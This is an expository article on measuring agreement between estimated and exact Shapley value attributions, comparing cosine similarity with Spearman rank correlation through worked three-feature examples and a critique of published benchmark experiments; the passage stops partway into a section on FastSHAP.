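# Cosine similarity and Spearman rank correlation as measures of agreement between estimated and exact Shapley values

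## Shapley values, their estimates and the two scores

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain model predictions. In that use, the participants are the features of one input, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and the proceeds are the model's output. Each feature gets a number for its share of the output, and the list of these numbers is the attribution vector for that prediction.

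Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for most models, so researchers estimate them. To evaluate an estimator, they compare its attribution vectors with vectors of reference values, which are exact or nearly exact Shapley values. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, while Spearman rank correlation measures how closely they agree on the order of the features. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) used both to evaluate a neural network that outputs Shapley values along with its predictions, averaging each score over all the predictions in a test set. The two scores can disagree, even with only three features.

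### The value, with a worked game

A coalition game has a set D of d players and a function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S (any subset of the players) and zero to the empty one. When the game comes from a model, v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S, minus its baseline output, which is what it gives with no features at all. Take three features, A, B and C, and let

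v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2, v(C) = 0, v(AB) = 8, v(AC) = 4, v(BC) = 3, v(ABC) = 9.

On its own, A is worth 4. To a coalition that already has B it is worth 6, since v(AB) − v(B) = 6. So A's contribution depends on which features are there before it, and Shapley's solution is to average. Let the features join one at a time in some order, and note how much v rises as each one joins. That rise is the feature's marginal contribution. Then do the same for every possible order:

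| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The exact values are (5, 3.5, 0.5). Feature C gets 0.5 because it adds 1 whenever B is already present. A null feature, which never changes the output, would get zero.

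Many orders put the same coalition in front of a feature, so the average can also run over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, |S| is the size of S, and the sum covers every coalition S that leaves i out. The first bracket counts the orders in which the members of S arrive before i and the remaining features follow. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that the members of S can arrive in |S|! ways and the remaining features in (d − |S| − 1)! ways.

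Every row of the table sums to 9 because the rises along any order take v from zero to v(ABC). The averages therefore sum to 9 as well. This property, that Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, is called efficiency. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP framework, calls it local accuracy.

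Efficiency is one of the four conditions from which Shapley derived the rule. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list the others: equal values for players who add the same to every coalition, zero for a player who adds nothing, and linearity (the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each). Only one rule meets all four, so once v is fixed, there is a single correct answer to compare an estimate with. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's view that their own version of the conditions could do without the one about equal players.

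### How estimators avoid the full calculation

The formula uses the value of every coalition, and d features have 2^d coalitions. That is 8 in the example, 65,536 for sixteen features and over a billion for thirty. Computing a single v(S) can also take many runs of the model, because one common way to handle missing features is to fill them in from the rows of a background dataset and average the outputs. Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard in general, which computer scientists regard as even harder than NP-hard, though Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that this does not rule out fast computation in particular cases.

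Permutation sampling draws n orders at random from the rows of the table above and averages the marginal contributions along them. Each order requires d + 1 evaluations of v, because the value at the end of one step is reused at the start of the next. The estimate is unbiased, and Mitchell and colleagues give its convergence rate as 1/√n. In the example, the expected squared error is 17/6 (about 2.83) for one random order and 17/(6n) for n independent orders.

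The examples from here on use two single-order estimates. The order A, C, B gives (4, 5, 0), and the order B, A, C gives (6, 2, 1). Their errors, (−1, 1.5, −0.5) and (1, −1.5, 0.5), are equal in size and opposite in sign because the game has only pairwise interactions. A and B together yield 2 more than they do separately, B and C yield 1 more, and the trio adds nothing further. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that for any such game, averaging the estimates from an order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. The reverse of A, C, B is B, C, A, which also gives (6, 2, 1), so the average of the two estimates is the exact (5, 3.5, 0.5).

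KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reaches the same values by regression. It gives each feature a number and tries to make v(S) come out as the sum of the numbers for the features in S. No choice of numbers fits every coalition when features interact, so the method minimises the weighted squared misfit, with the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

for a coalition of size |S|, where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The numbers must also sum to v(D), which builds efficiency in. If the fit covers all the coalitions, its solution is the exact Shapley values.

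With three features, every coalition of one or two features has weight 1/3. At (5, 3.5, 0.5), the misfits are −1, −1.5 and −0.5 for A, B and C, and −0.5, −1.5 and −1 for AB, AC and BC. The misfits of the coalitions that contain A sum to −3, as do those for B and for C. Shifting a little credit from one feature to another therefore does not improve the fit, which is the condition for a minimum when the total is fixed.

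KernelSHAP saves computation by fitting only a random sample of coalitions. Suppose the sample contains only A and B. The fit passes through both, and efficiency determines the third value, giving the poor estimate (4, 2, 3). Adding the complements, BC and AC, makes the estimate exact, again because no interaction involves more than two features. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed pairing each coalition with its complement and found that this cut the number of samples needed about ninefold on average. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, later explained that pairing helps in any game because paired KernelSHAP returns the same estimates as a larger regression with a term for every pair of features.

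Estimates from both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling satisfy efficiency. KernelSHAP imposes the sum as a constraint, and in permutation sampling the marginal contributions in each order already add up to v(D), as *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes. Their estimates therefore have the same total as the reference, which tends to raise their cosine similarity to it.

### Exact references and converged ones

With few features, exact Shapley values can be computed by evaluating every coalition. Fumagalli and colleagues did this for image and text models with up to 16 players, where a player is a region of the image or a piece of the text. Some models have enough structure to make enumeration unnecessary. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. TreeSHAP, the algorithm behind *Explainable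 AI for Trees* (2019), computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees in time that grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth, whereas the time for enumeration doubles with every added feature. Fumagalli and colleagues used TreeSHAP to compute exact references for datasets with up to 101 features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists other model classes with exact algorithms, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

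Exact methods for ordinary neural networks had to enumerate coalitions. Boetius and colleagues complain that researchers therefore tested estimators on very small networks or on other kinds of model, which may not resemble the networks people want to explain. Their algorithm sorts the coalitions into groups, proves an upper and a lower bound on the marginal contributions within each group, and keeps splitting groups until the bounds on the Shapley value are as tight as the user wants. The worst-case running time is still exponential. Because the bounds are proven, they show which of two features ranks higher when the features' intervals do not overlap.

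Shapley values are exact only for a particular game v. A researcher can fill in missing features independently of the known ones (the interventional choice) or conditionally on them (the conditional choice), and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent. The most common form of TreeSHAP estimates the effect of missing features from training statistics stored in the tree. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, call this form path-dependent. Samplers typically use the interventional choice, and Mayer and Wüthrich warn that their results usually differ from those of path-dependent TreeSHAP. A benchmark that scores an interventional sampler against path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore measures both sampling error and the difference between the two games, and more samples reduce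 only the sampling error. Fumagalli and colleagues avoided this problem by running every estimator on the path-dependent game.

Rounding error is a smaller problem. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests a tree explainer's arithmetic by measuring how far its values miss efficiency in the worst case. It counts a gap below 10⁻¹² as exact and one above 10⁻⁴ as broken. The test can detect a faulty reference, but passing it doesn't prove the reference is correct, because wrong values such as (4, 5, 0) can also sum to 9. Rounding error too small to noticeably change the cosine similarity can still break an exact tie and change the ranks.

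When no exact method is practical, researchers run a sampler for a long time and treat the result as the truth. Alkhatib and colleagues obtained what they call ground truth by running an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP until it converged. Covert and Lee, who introduced the variant, also used converged samples as their "true" values. On Covert and Lee's four datasets, the unbiased variant needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as ordinary KernelSHAP to reach the same squared error. They recommend the ordinary version, whose bias they found negligible.

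Covert and Lee propose treating the estimates as converged, and stopping, when the largest standard deviation among the estimated values falls below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest values, with t = 0.01 as an example. In the three-feature game that gap is 4.5, so the standard deviation must drop below 0.045. Permutation sampling would need about 780 random orders to reach that level, although the game has only six distinct orders. Halving t would quadruple the number of samples needed. A reference that passes this test has values close to the exact ones, but it may still rank two features in the wrong order if their values differ by less than the remaining error (a near-tie).

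### The two formulas

Write r for the reference values and e for the estimate. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(r, e) = Σ rᵢeᵢ / [ √(Σ rᵢ²) × √(Σ eᵢ²) ]

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction. The reference, (5, 3.5, 0.5), has length √37.5. The first estimate, (4, 5, 0), has length √41, and its dot product with the reference is 20 + 17.5 + 0 = 37.5, so the cosine is 0.956, an angle of about 17 degrees. The second estimate, (6, 2, 1), has the same length and the same dot product, 30 + 7 + 0.5 = 37.5, so its cosine is also 0.956. The squared error, or squared distance from the reference, is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5 for both estimates.

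Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after each has had its own mean subtracted. Both estimates have the same Pearson correlation with the reference, 0.866. Spearman rank correlation, usually written ρ, goes one step further and replaces every entry by its rank before taking the Pearson correlation. If neither vector contains ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ gᵢ² / [ d (d² − 1) ]

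where gᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. Counting up from the smallest value, the reference ranks A, B and C as 3, 2, 1. The second estimate has the same ranks, so its Spearman correlation is 1. The first has 2, 3, 1, because it puts B above A. Its rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

The two estimates are equally good by cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and squared error, but their Spearman correlations differ by 0.5, partly because the example is so small. With three features and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so even the smallest ranking error, a swap of two neighbouring ranks, lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

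Tied entries share the average of the ranks they occupy. The order A, B, C gives the estimate (4, 4, 1), where A and B tie for ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. The Pearson correlation between (3, 2, 1) and (2.5, 2.5, 1) is 0.866. The short formula would incorrectly give 0.875 because it holds only without ties. The ranks here follow the signed values, so a feature with a large negative attribution comes last, below a feature with no effect. Ranking by absolute value would put it near the top and give a different score.

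### Changes that leave a score as it was

Much of the difference between the scores is in which changes to an estimate do not affect them. The examples in the table start from the estimate (6, 2, 1) and use the same reference as before.

| Change to every entry | Example | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 2, 1) | 0.956 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Multiply by a positive number | Double: (12, 4, 2) | Unchanged, 0.956 | Unchanged, 0.866 | Unchanged, 1 |
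| Add the same constant | Subtract 3: (3, −1, −2) | Changes, 0.458 | Unchanged, 0.866 | Unchanged, 1 |
| Apply any other strictly increasing function (not a straight line) | Square: (36, 4, 1) | Changes, 0.877 | Changes, 0.804 | Unchanged, 1 |

The same holds for changes to the reference, since all three scores are symmetric in the two vectors. Doubling the estimate raises its squared error from 3.5 to 51.5 but leaves all three scores unchanged.

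An estimator that satisfies efficiency cannot produce the doubled vector or the shifted one, because neither sums to 9, but it can produce a vector that combines the two changes. Doubling each entry's distance from the mean of 3 turns (6, 2, 1) into (9, 1, −1), which still sums to 9. C's value is now negative, meaning that C lowers the output under this estimate. Pearson and Spearman stay at 0.866 and 1, while cosine falls to 0.860.

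Both scores are undefined for some inputs. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, so it is undefined when either vector is all zeros, as the reference is if no feature ever changes the output. Spearman and Pearson correlation are undefined whenever all the entries of either vector are equal, including when they are all zero, because subtracting the mean then leaves only zeros. A reference with equal entries can arise from an ordinary game. For example, if three interchangeable features have v(S) = |S|², coalitions of one, two and three features are worth 1, 4 and 9. The exact Shapley values are (3, 3, 3), and a single ordering of the features gives an estimate such as (1, 3, 5). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.878, but their Spearman correlation is undefined.

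## The case for comparing rankings

People usually read an explanation as a list of features ranked by importance. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) therefore argue that Spearman rank correlation is the most suitable score for comparing an explanation with the true importance of the features. An error that changes the values but not their order does no harm, because the user sees the same list. Rahnama and colleagues also want to compare methods whose scores have different meanings, and ranks put them all on the same scale.

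*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) calls rank correlation a natural choice because explanation methods rank all the features by importance. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) limits this argument to tabular data, where users see the features sorted, and suggests that cosine similarity may be the better score for text and images.

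Rahnama and colleagues concede that when a dataset has many unimportant features, the order of those features is more or less random, which lowers the Spearman correlation of every method.

### What users look at

Some evidence suggests that users care more about order than about values. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 practitioners what makes two explanations disagree. Eighteen said they look carefully at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features that interest them. The practitioners typically did not count a difference in values as a disagreement. But 19 called the sign of a contribution critical, and a ranking by absolute value omits the sign.

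The argument about scales is strongest when the explanation methods work in different ways. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares LIME with other explanation methods. LIME feeds a model random variations of an input, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the linear model's weights as attributions. By default it keeps only ten features, which tends to give each of them a higher score, so the thesis uses Spearman correlation instead of comparing the scores directly. It also measures the overlap between the methods' top ten features, because a teacher can act on only a few.

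This argument has little force for Shapley value estimates, which are already in the same units as their reference. A change of scale affects Euclidean distance but not cosine similarity, and a small error can turn a vector only slightly. If the error is 1% as long as the reference, the cosine is at least 0.99995. Rahnama and colleagues therefore overstate the sensitivity of cosine similarity when they write that differences in scale, and small changes that preserve the order, might drastically affect it or Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity also runs from −1 to 1 and shows direction as well as strength, which they count as advantages of Spearman correlation.

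The remaining argument is that if the user sees only a sorted list of features, an estimate with the right order is as good as the exact values. In the three-feature game, (6, 2, 1) would then be a perfect estimate of (5, 3.5, 0.5), although it overstates A by a fifth and understates B by more than two fifths.

### Errors at the top and at the bottom

People read a sorted list from the top and may not reach the bottom. Rahnama and colleagues write that giving a low score to a highly important feature should be penalized more than giving a wrong score to a modestly important one, and they call Spearman optimal for this. The formula only partly supports their claim, because Spearman depends on how many places each feature has moved, and a move of one place lowers it by the same amount anywhere in the list. The following table shows how much some errors lower Spearman in a list of ten features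 without ties.

| Error | Sum of squared rank differences | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 change places | 2 | 0.988 |
| Ranks 9 and 10 change places | 2 | 0.988 |
| Rank 5 drops to last, and those below it move up | 30 | 0.818 |
| Rank 1 drops to last, and the others move up | 90 | 0.455 |
| Rank 10 rises to first, and the others move down | 90 | 0.455 |

Ranking the most important feature last lowers the Spearman correlation more than any misplacement of a feature in the middle, because the top feature can fall further. But the least important feature can rise just as far, so misplacing it can lower the correlation by as much. A good estimator is most likely to err by swapping two neighbouring features. With ten features, such a swap lowers the correlation by 0.012, whether or not the user would ever see it.

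Cosine similarity does distinguish the two swaps when the values are uneven. Suppose each of the ten values is half the one above it. Swapping the top two lowers the cosine to 0.81, while swapping the bottom two leaves it above 0.99999. In this example, cosine gives the largest values the extra weight that Rahnama and colleagues wanted from Spearman. The journal version of their paper, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023), still recommends Spearman for tabular data but drops the argument about highly important features.

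Unlike Spearman, some rank-based scores give more weight to the top of the ranking. Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues used two such scores in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* to evaluate explanations of a model that ranks search results. One was rank-biased overlap, which compares two lists at successive depths and gives the shallow depths more weight. The other was the area under the curve of top-k overlap, for k from one to the number of features.

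With 100 features, rank-biased overlap barely separated the methods from chance. Random attributions scored between 0.19 and 0.22, and the actual methods between 0.11 and 0.24. The second score did better. The best method reached 2.46, and random attributions never exceeded 1.95. Rank-biased overlap may have done badly because it depends mostly on the first few positions and therefore uses less information.

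### Signed and absolute ranks

Rahnama and colleagues rank attributions by absolute value because tools such as LIME choose which features to show that way. This matters when some attributions are negative. For example, if the exact values are (5, −4, 1), an estimate of (5, 4, 1) has the wrong sign for the second feature.

In absolute value, both vectors are (5, 4, 1), so the Spearman correlation is 1. By signed value, the exact ranks are 3, 1, 2 and the estimated ranks are 3, 2, 1. Two features are off by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The cosine similarity of the signed vectors is (25 − 16 + 1)/42 = 0.24.

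An estimator that satisfies efficiency could not return (5, 4, 1), because the exact values sum to 2 and this estimate sums to 10. But it could return (−5, 4, 3), which sums to 2. This estimate has the same order by absolute value as the exact values, so its absolute Spearman correlation is again 1, though the two largest attributions have the wrong sign. Its signed Spearman correlation is −1 and its cosine similarity is −0.83.

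Most of the practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study would notice the error if an explanation showed a feature counting in a loan applicant's favour when it actually counted against them. But signed ranking also has a weakness, because it puts large negative attributions last, and most users do not see the list in that order. To score the list users do see, an evaluator could rank features by absolute value and report separately how many of the top features have the right sign.

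Absolute ranking can also make unrelated vectors look alike. *A Note about* (2018), a comment on a paper about explanations of neural networks, gives an example with images. It discusses integrated gradients, a method that compares an image with a baseline and gives zero to any pixel that is the same in both, whatever the network is. If the same half of the entries is zero in both vectors and the rest are random positive numbers, the Spearman correlation is above 0.8.

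This happens because the shared zeros sit together at the bottom of both lists. If a share z of the entries is zero in both vectors and the order of the rest is unrelated, the expected correlation in a long list is about

3z / (1 + z + z²)

which is 0.857 for z = 0.5. If the nonzero entries kept their signs, and positive and negative signs were equally likely, the zeros would sit in the middle of both lists and the expected correlation would be zero.

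### The three-feature example

To show that the choice of score matters, Rahnama and colleagues compare two explanations with a reference of (0.32, 0.2, 0.42). The first explanation is (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) and the second is (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). In 2021 they drew only the conclusion that the first is more accurate by Spearman. The journal version and Rahnama's paper on the blame problem add that cosine and Euclidean similarity favour the second. Recomputing the example gives a different result:

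| Score | First explanation | Second explanation | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1 | −1 | First |
| Cosine similarity | 0.992 | 0.816 | First |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.179 | 0.335 | First |

All three scores favour the first explanation. The papers print cosines of 0.99 and 0.81, and Euclidean scores of 0.179 and 0.28. Both papers define Euclidean similarity as, in effect, one divided by the distance, but 0.179 is the distance itself, so anyone who reads the two Euclidean scores as similarities will wrongly prefer the second explanation. The 0.28 is also miscalculated, since the squared differences of 0.0121, 0.01 and 0.09 sum to 0.1121, whose square root is 0.335.

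It is easy to find two explanations on which the scores disagree. With the same reference, (0.05, 0.01, 0.9) has the right order and a Spearman correlation of 1, but its cosine is only 0.778 because it assigns nearly everything to the third feature. The explanation (0.32, 0.2, 0.31) has two exact values and a third that is too low, which gives it a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.989. The first explanation is better for someone who only needs to know which feature comes first, while the second is better for almost anyone who uses the values.

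### The experiment on 20 datasets

Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance on 20 tabular datasets. Permutation importance replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. LIME and KernelSHAP used 5,000 samples per explanation.

For a reference, Rahnama and colleagues used two classifiers whose log-odds can be split into one term per feature. In logistic regression, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted probability p, is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so each feature's term is its weight times its value. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so its log-odds also has one term per feature. They took these terms as the true importance scores and had all three methods explain the log-odds.

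For both classifiers, permutation importance came first by Spearman correlation and LIME came first by cosine similarity. The paper prints the same two rows of numbers in two tables but swaps their cosine and Euclidean labels, so it is unclear which row is which. The table below calls them rows A and B. LIME leads in both, so it comes first by cosine similarity either way. The last three rows of the table come from the journal version.

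| Average score | Logistic: LIME | Logistic: SHAP | Logistic: permutation | Bayes: LIME | Bayes: SHAP | Bayes: permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Spearman | 0.497 | 0.396 | **0.550** | 0.552 | 0.401 | **0.629** |
| 2021, row A | **0.702** | 0.598 | 0.646 | **0.741** | 0.469 | 0.692 |
| 2021, row B | **0.397** | 0.385 | 0.394 | **0.278** | 0.253 | 0.274 |
| 2023, Spearman | **0.258** | 0.212 | 0.237 | 0.137 | **0.228** | 0.115 |
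| 2023, cosine | 0.008 | 0.036 | **0.253** | 0.012 | 0.031 | **0.198** |
| 2023, Euclidean | 0.495 | **0.503** | 0.484 | 0.228 | **0.264** | 0.256 |

For the journal version, Rahnama and colleagues added 20 regression datasets, and the results for the classifiers changed. Permutation importance now wins by cosine and loses by Spearman, the reverse of 2021. They also tested whether the three methods differ in accuracy and found no significant difference for the classifiers (p = 0.83 for both), so which methods win by Spearman in the later version may be due to chance.

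The low correlations also undercut their 2021 argument that unimportant features did not distort the results. They had reasoned that at least one method usually averaged more than 0.4 on a given dataset, which was true for 36 of the 40 combinations of dataset and classifier. In the journal version it is true for only 14, and the argument no longer appears.

The comparison between the two scores may also be uneven. According to the journal version, it compares absolute values, but for linear regression it reports an average cosine of −0.342 for permutation importance. Two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine, so at least this figure must come from signed values. On the same datasets, SHAP has an average Spearman correlation of 0.92 but an average cosine of only 0.075. Part of that gap could come from signs, if only the cosine takes them into account.

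### The reference and the Shapley values

A further problem is that the additive terms are generally not Shapley values. The log-odds of a logistic regression is a linear function of the features. If the explainer fills in missing features independently of the known ones, the Shapley value of feature j is therefore its weight wⱼ times the difference between its value xⱼ and its background mean mⱼ:

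φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

Rahnama and colleagues use wⱼxⱼ as their reference. It equals the exact Shapley value only if the feature's weight wⱼ or its background mean mⱼ is zero.

Their illustration shows how much this can matter. They fit a logistic regression to the logical AND of two inputs and get a weight of 0.422 for each. For the input (1, 0), the additive terms are (0.422, 0). If the background data consist of the four possible inputs, both features have a mean of 0.5, and the exact Shapley values are (0.211, −0.211). The second value is negative because that feature is 0, which is below its mean. Exact Shapley values would score only 0.707 by cosine similarity against the additive terms. The Spearman correlation of the absolute values would be undefined because the two absolute Shapley values are tied.

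In the experiment, Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features to have a mean of zero. They coded categorical features as columns of zeros and ones, whose means are positive. For naive Bayes, each feature's term, rather than the feature itself, must average zero over the background data, which standardising does not ensure.

The formula also casts doubt on their explanation of the results. They were surprised that permutation importance did so well on Spearman correlation, and attributed its lower cosine similarity to its scores not being additive. But their version of permutation importance subtracts the original output from the output after replacement. For a weighted sum, this difference averages wⱼ(mⱼ − xⱼ), which is the Shapley value with its sign reversed. The absolute values of permutation importance and exact SHAP should therefore be identical if both use the same background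 data. KernelSHAP should also have no sampling error here, because without interactions its regression fits every coalition perfectly.

So the gap between 0.550 for permutation importance and 0.396 for SHAP must come from something else, such as different background data or software settings. The published formulas also do not explain the results on individual datasets. Pima Indians and Banknote contain only numerical features, so after standardisation both methods should have a Spearman correlation close to 1 for logistic regression. But permutation importance scored 0.593 on Pima Indians and 0.778 on Banknote, while SHAP scored 0.856 and 0.898.

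Rescaling the features changed the results again. Min-max scaling maps each feature to the range from 0 to 1, which moves its mean away from zero. With this scaling, the average Spearman correlation of permutation importance for logistic regression fell from 0.550 to 0.165, as expected from the formula. The correlation for SHAP, however, stayed at 0.397, and it rose to 0.618 with scaling based on medians and quartiles. The accuracy of the classifiers hardly changed.

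A poor score for SHAP in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that it estimates Shapley values badly, and the experiment can't show which score better detects estimation error. Other comparisons with logistic regression had different results. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), which used text data, the features SHAP selected matched the model's own with two exceptions, while LIME shared only two features with the model. One possible reason is that most words are absent from most documents, so their background means are close to zero and the additive terms are close to the Shapley values.

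Seldon's software tutorial *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP* avoids the problem by comparing KernelSHAP's estimates with the exact Shapley values of a logistic regression. It uses the Adult dataset, one of the 20 in the experiment, and also examines how the size of the background dataset affects the estimates.

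## The case for comparing directions

A user can learn from a ranked list that income counted for more than age, but not whether it counted for slightly more or fifty times more. Cosine similarity takes this difference into account, because it equals 1 only when the vector of estimated Shapley values is a positive multiple of the exact one, so that the ratio between any two features' values is the same in both.

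Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, chose cosine similarity because they wanted a score that responds to the signed size of each attribution as well as its rank, and they did not mind if an estimate had the wrong overall scale. They work on training data attribution, which explains a model's behaviour by the examples it learned from rather than by the features of an input. As they point out, cosine similarity is equivalent to squared error once both vectors are scaled to length 1. The squared distance between them is then 2 − 2 cos, so the estimate with the higher cosine is also the closer one.

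Wei and colleagues call cosine similarity more demanding than Pearson correlation, because Pearson is unaffected when every entry is off by the same constant. For Shapley values such an offset is an error, because it gives null features nonzero values. Wei and colleagues adjusted their attribution scores in two ways, one of which left a constant offset that varied during training. With that adjustment, the cosine curves became very noisy on two of their six datasets.

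### Large values and wrong signs

How far the cosine falls when one feature is wrong depends on that feature's share of the reference's squared length, s = rᵢ² / Σ r². If the estimate is otherwise exact, setting feature i to zero gives a cosine of √(1 − s), and reversing its sign gives 1 − 2s. For the three-feature game, with reference (5, 3.5, 0.5), the results are:

| Feature | Share of squared length | Cosine if set to zero | Cosine if sign reversed | Spearman if sign reversed |
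|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7% | 0.577 | −0.333 | −0.5 |
| B | 32.7% | 0.821 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7% | 0.997 | 0.987 | 1 |

Reversing the sign of A lowers the cosine similarity sharply, while reversing the sign of C lowers it by only 0.013. Spearman correlation does not change when C's sign is reversed, because C ranks last either way. Cosine similarity also falls when an estimate gives a large value to a feature whose reference value is small. For example, it is 0.823 if C gets 5 instead of 0.5. These altered vectors do not sum to 9, so KernelSHAP could not return them.

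Cosine similarity is more stable than Pearson or Spearman correlation when attributions are nearly equal. If the reference is (3.1, 3, 2.9) and the estimate is (2.9, 3, 3.1), two features are off by 0.2 and the cosine is 0.9985. Pearson and Spearman are both −1, the lowest possible value. In *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, Wang and Kong (2022) object to Pearson because a slight change can swing it from −1 to 1 when attributions vary little.

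### How much a cosine leaves unexplained

A cosine of 0.9 sounds close to perfect. To see how much error it allows, suppose that a user may multiply the whole estimate e by any number a, and picks the one that brings it closest to the reference r. Writing |r| for the length of r, the squared error is

|r − ae|² = |r|² − 2a(r·e) + a²|e|²

This is smallest at a = (r·e) / |e|². Substituting that value gives

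|r|² − (r·e)² / |e|² = |r|² (1 − cos²)

So even the best single rescaling leaves a fraction 1 − cos² of the reference's squared length unexplained.

| Cosine | Squared length unexplained | Length of the remaining error, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 1.99% | 0.14 |

At a cosine similarity of 0.9, even the best rescaling of the estimate leaves a squared error of nearly a fifth of the reference's squared length, which makes the error over two fifths as long as the reference. For the estimate (4, 5, 0), the best multiplier, 0.915, lowers the squared error only from 3.5 to 3.2, so nearly all of the error is in the estimate's direction.

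The formula gives the same result for cosines of −0.9 and 0.9 only because a can be negative, which reverses the sign of every estimated value. If a must be positive, an estimate with a negative cosine can do no better than a vector of zeros.

Audio processing uses the same idea. The scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) measures the quality of a processed signal after finding the best single scaling factor. *SDR* (2018), which defines it, concedes that SI-SDR does not penalize wrong scaling.

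Some recent Shapley estimators reach very high cosines. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) explain predictions about graphs, such as molecules, by treating the nodes as players. They fit a compact model to the values of sampled coalitions, then compute that model's Shapley values without further sampling. They report a cosine above 0.99 with the exact values using as few as 50 evaluations of the original model. Two sampling methods needed 10 to 100 times as many evaluations to match this. When the cosine is above 0.99, multiplying the estimated vector by the best constant leaves a squared error of less than 2% of the exact vector's squared length.

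A limit on distance can still be stricter than a limit on cosine. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a measure of a language model's uncertainty to the tokens of a prompt, requires repeated calculations to have a median cosine of at least 0.99 and a median relative distance of at most 0.10. Relative distance is the distance between the two vectors divided by the length of one of them. The second condition in effect makes the first redundant, because a relative distance of at most 0.10 implies a cosine of at least √(1 − 0.10²), or about 0.995.

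### From score to training loss

Cosine similarity is differentiable, which gives it a practical advantage over rank-based scores. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, needs a loss that changes when the outputs change slightly. Ranks change only when two values cross, so the gradient of Spearman correlation is zero almost everywhere and undefined where they cross.

Wang and Kong had this problem with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how many pairs of features two vectors put in the same order and in opposite orders. To train image classifiers whose explanations would survive small malicious changes to the image, they added 1 − cos to the loss instead. They proved that, under certain conditions, the one of two vectors with the higher cosine also has an expected Kendall correlation at least as high as the other's. But the conditions rule out negative entries,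 which Shapley values often have. The result also concerns an average, so a particular estimate can have a higher cosine than another and still order the features less accurately.

*Good Teachers Explain* (2024) uses cosine in a similar way, to train a "student" network whose explanations resemble those of its "teacher".

### FastSHAP and FF-SHAP

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every prediction. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains one neural network, the explainer, that estimates all of an input's Shapley values at once. The loss is KernelSHAP's squared misfit. Each training step draws an input and a coalition S, adds up the explainer's values for the features in S, and squares the difference between that sum and v(S). If the explainer returns (4, 5, 0) for the three-feature game and the coalition is AB, the values add up to 9 while v(AB) is 8, so the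 loss is 1. Training doesn't require computing any Shapley values, but with enough data, a flexible enough network and efficiency enforced, the loss is lowest at the exact values.

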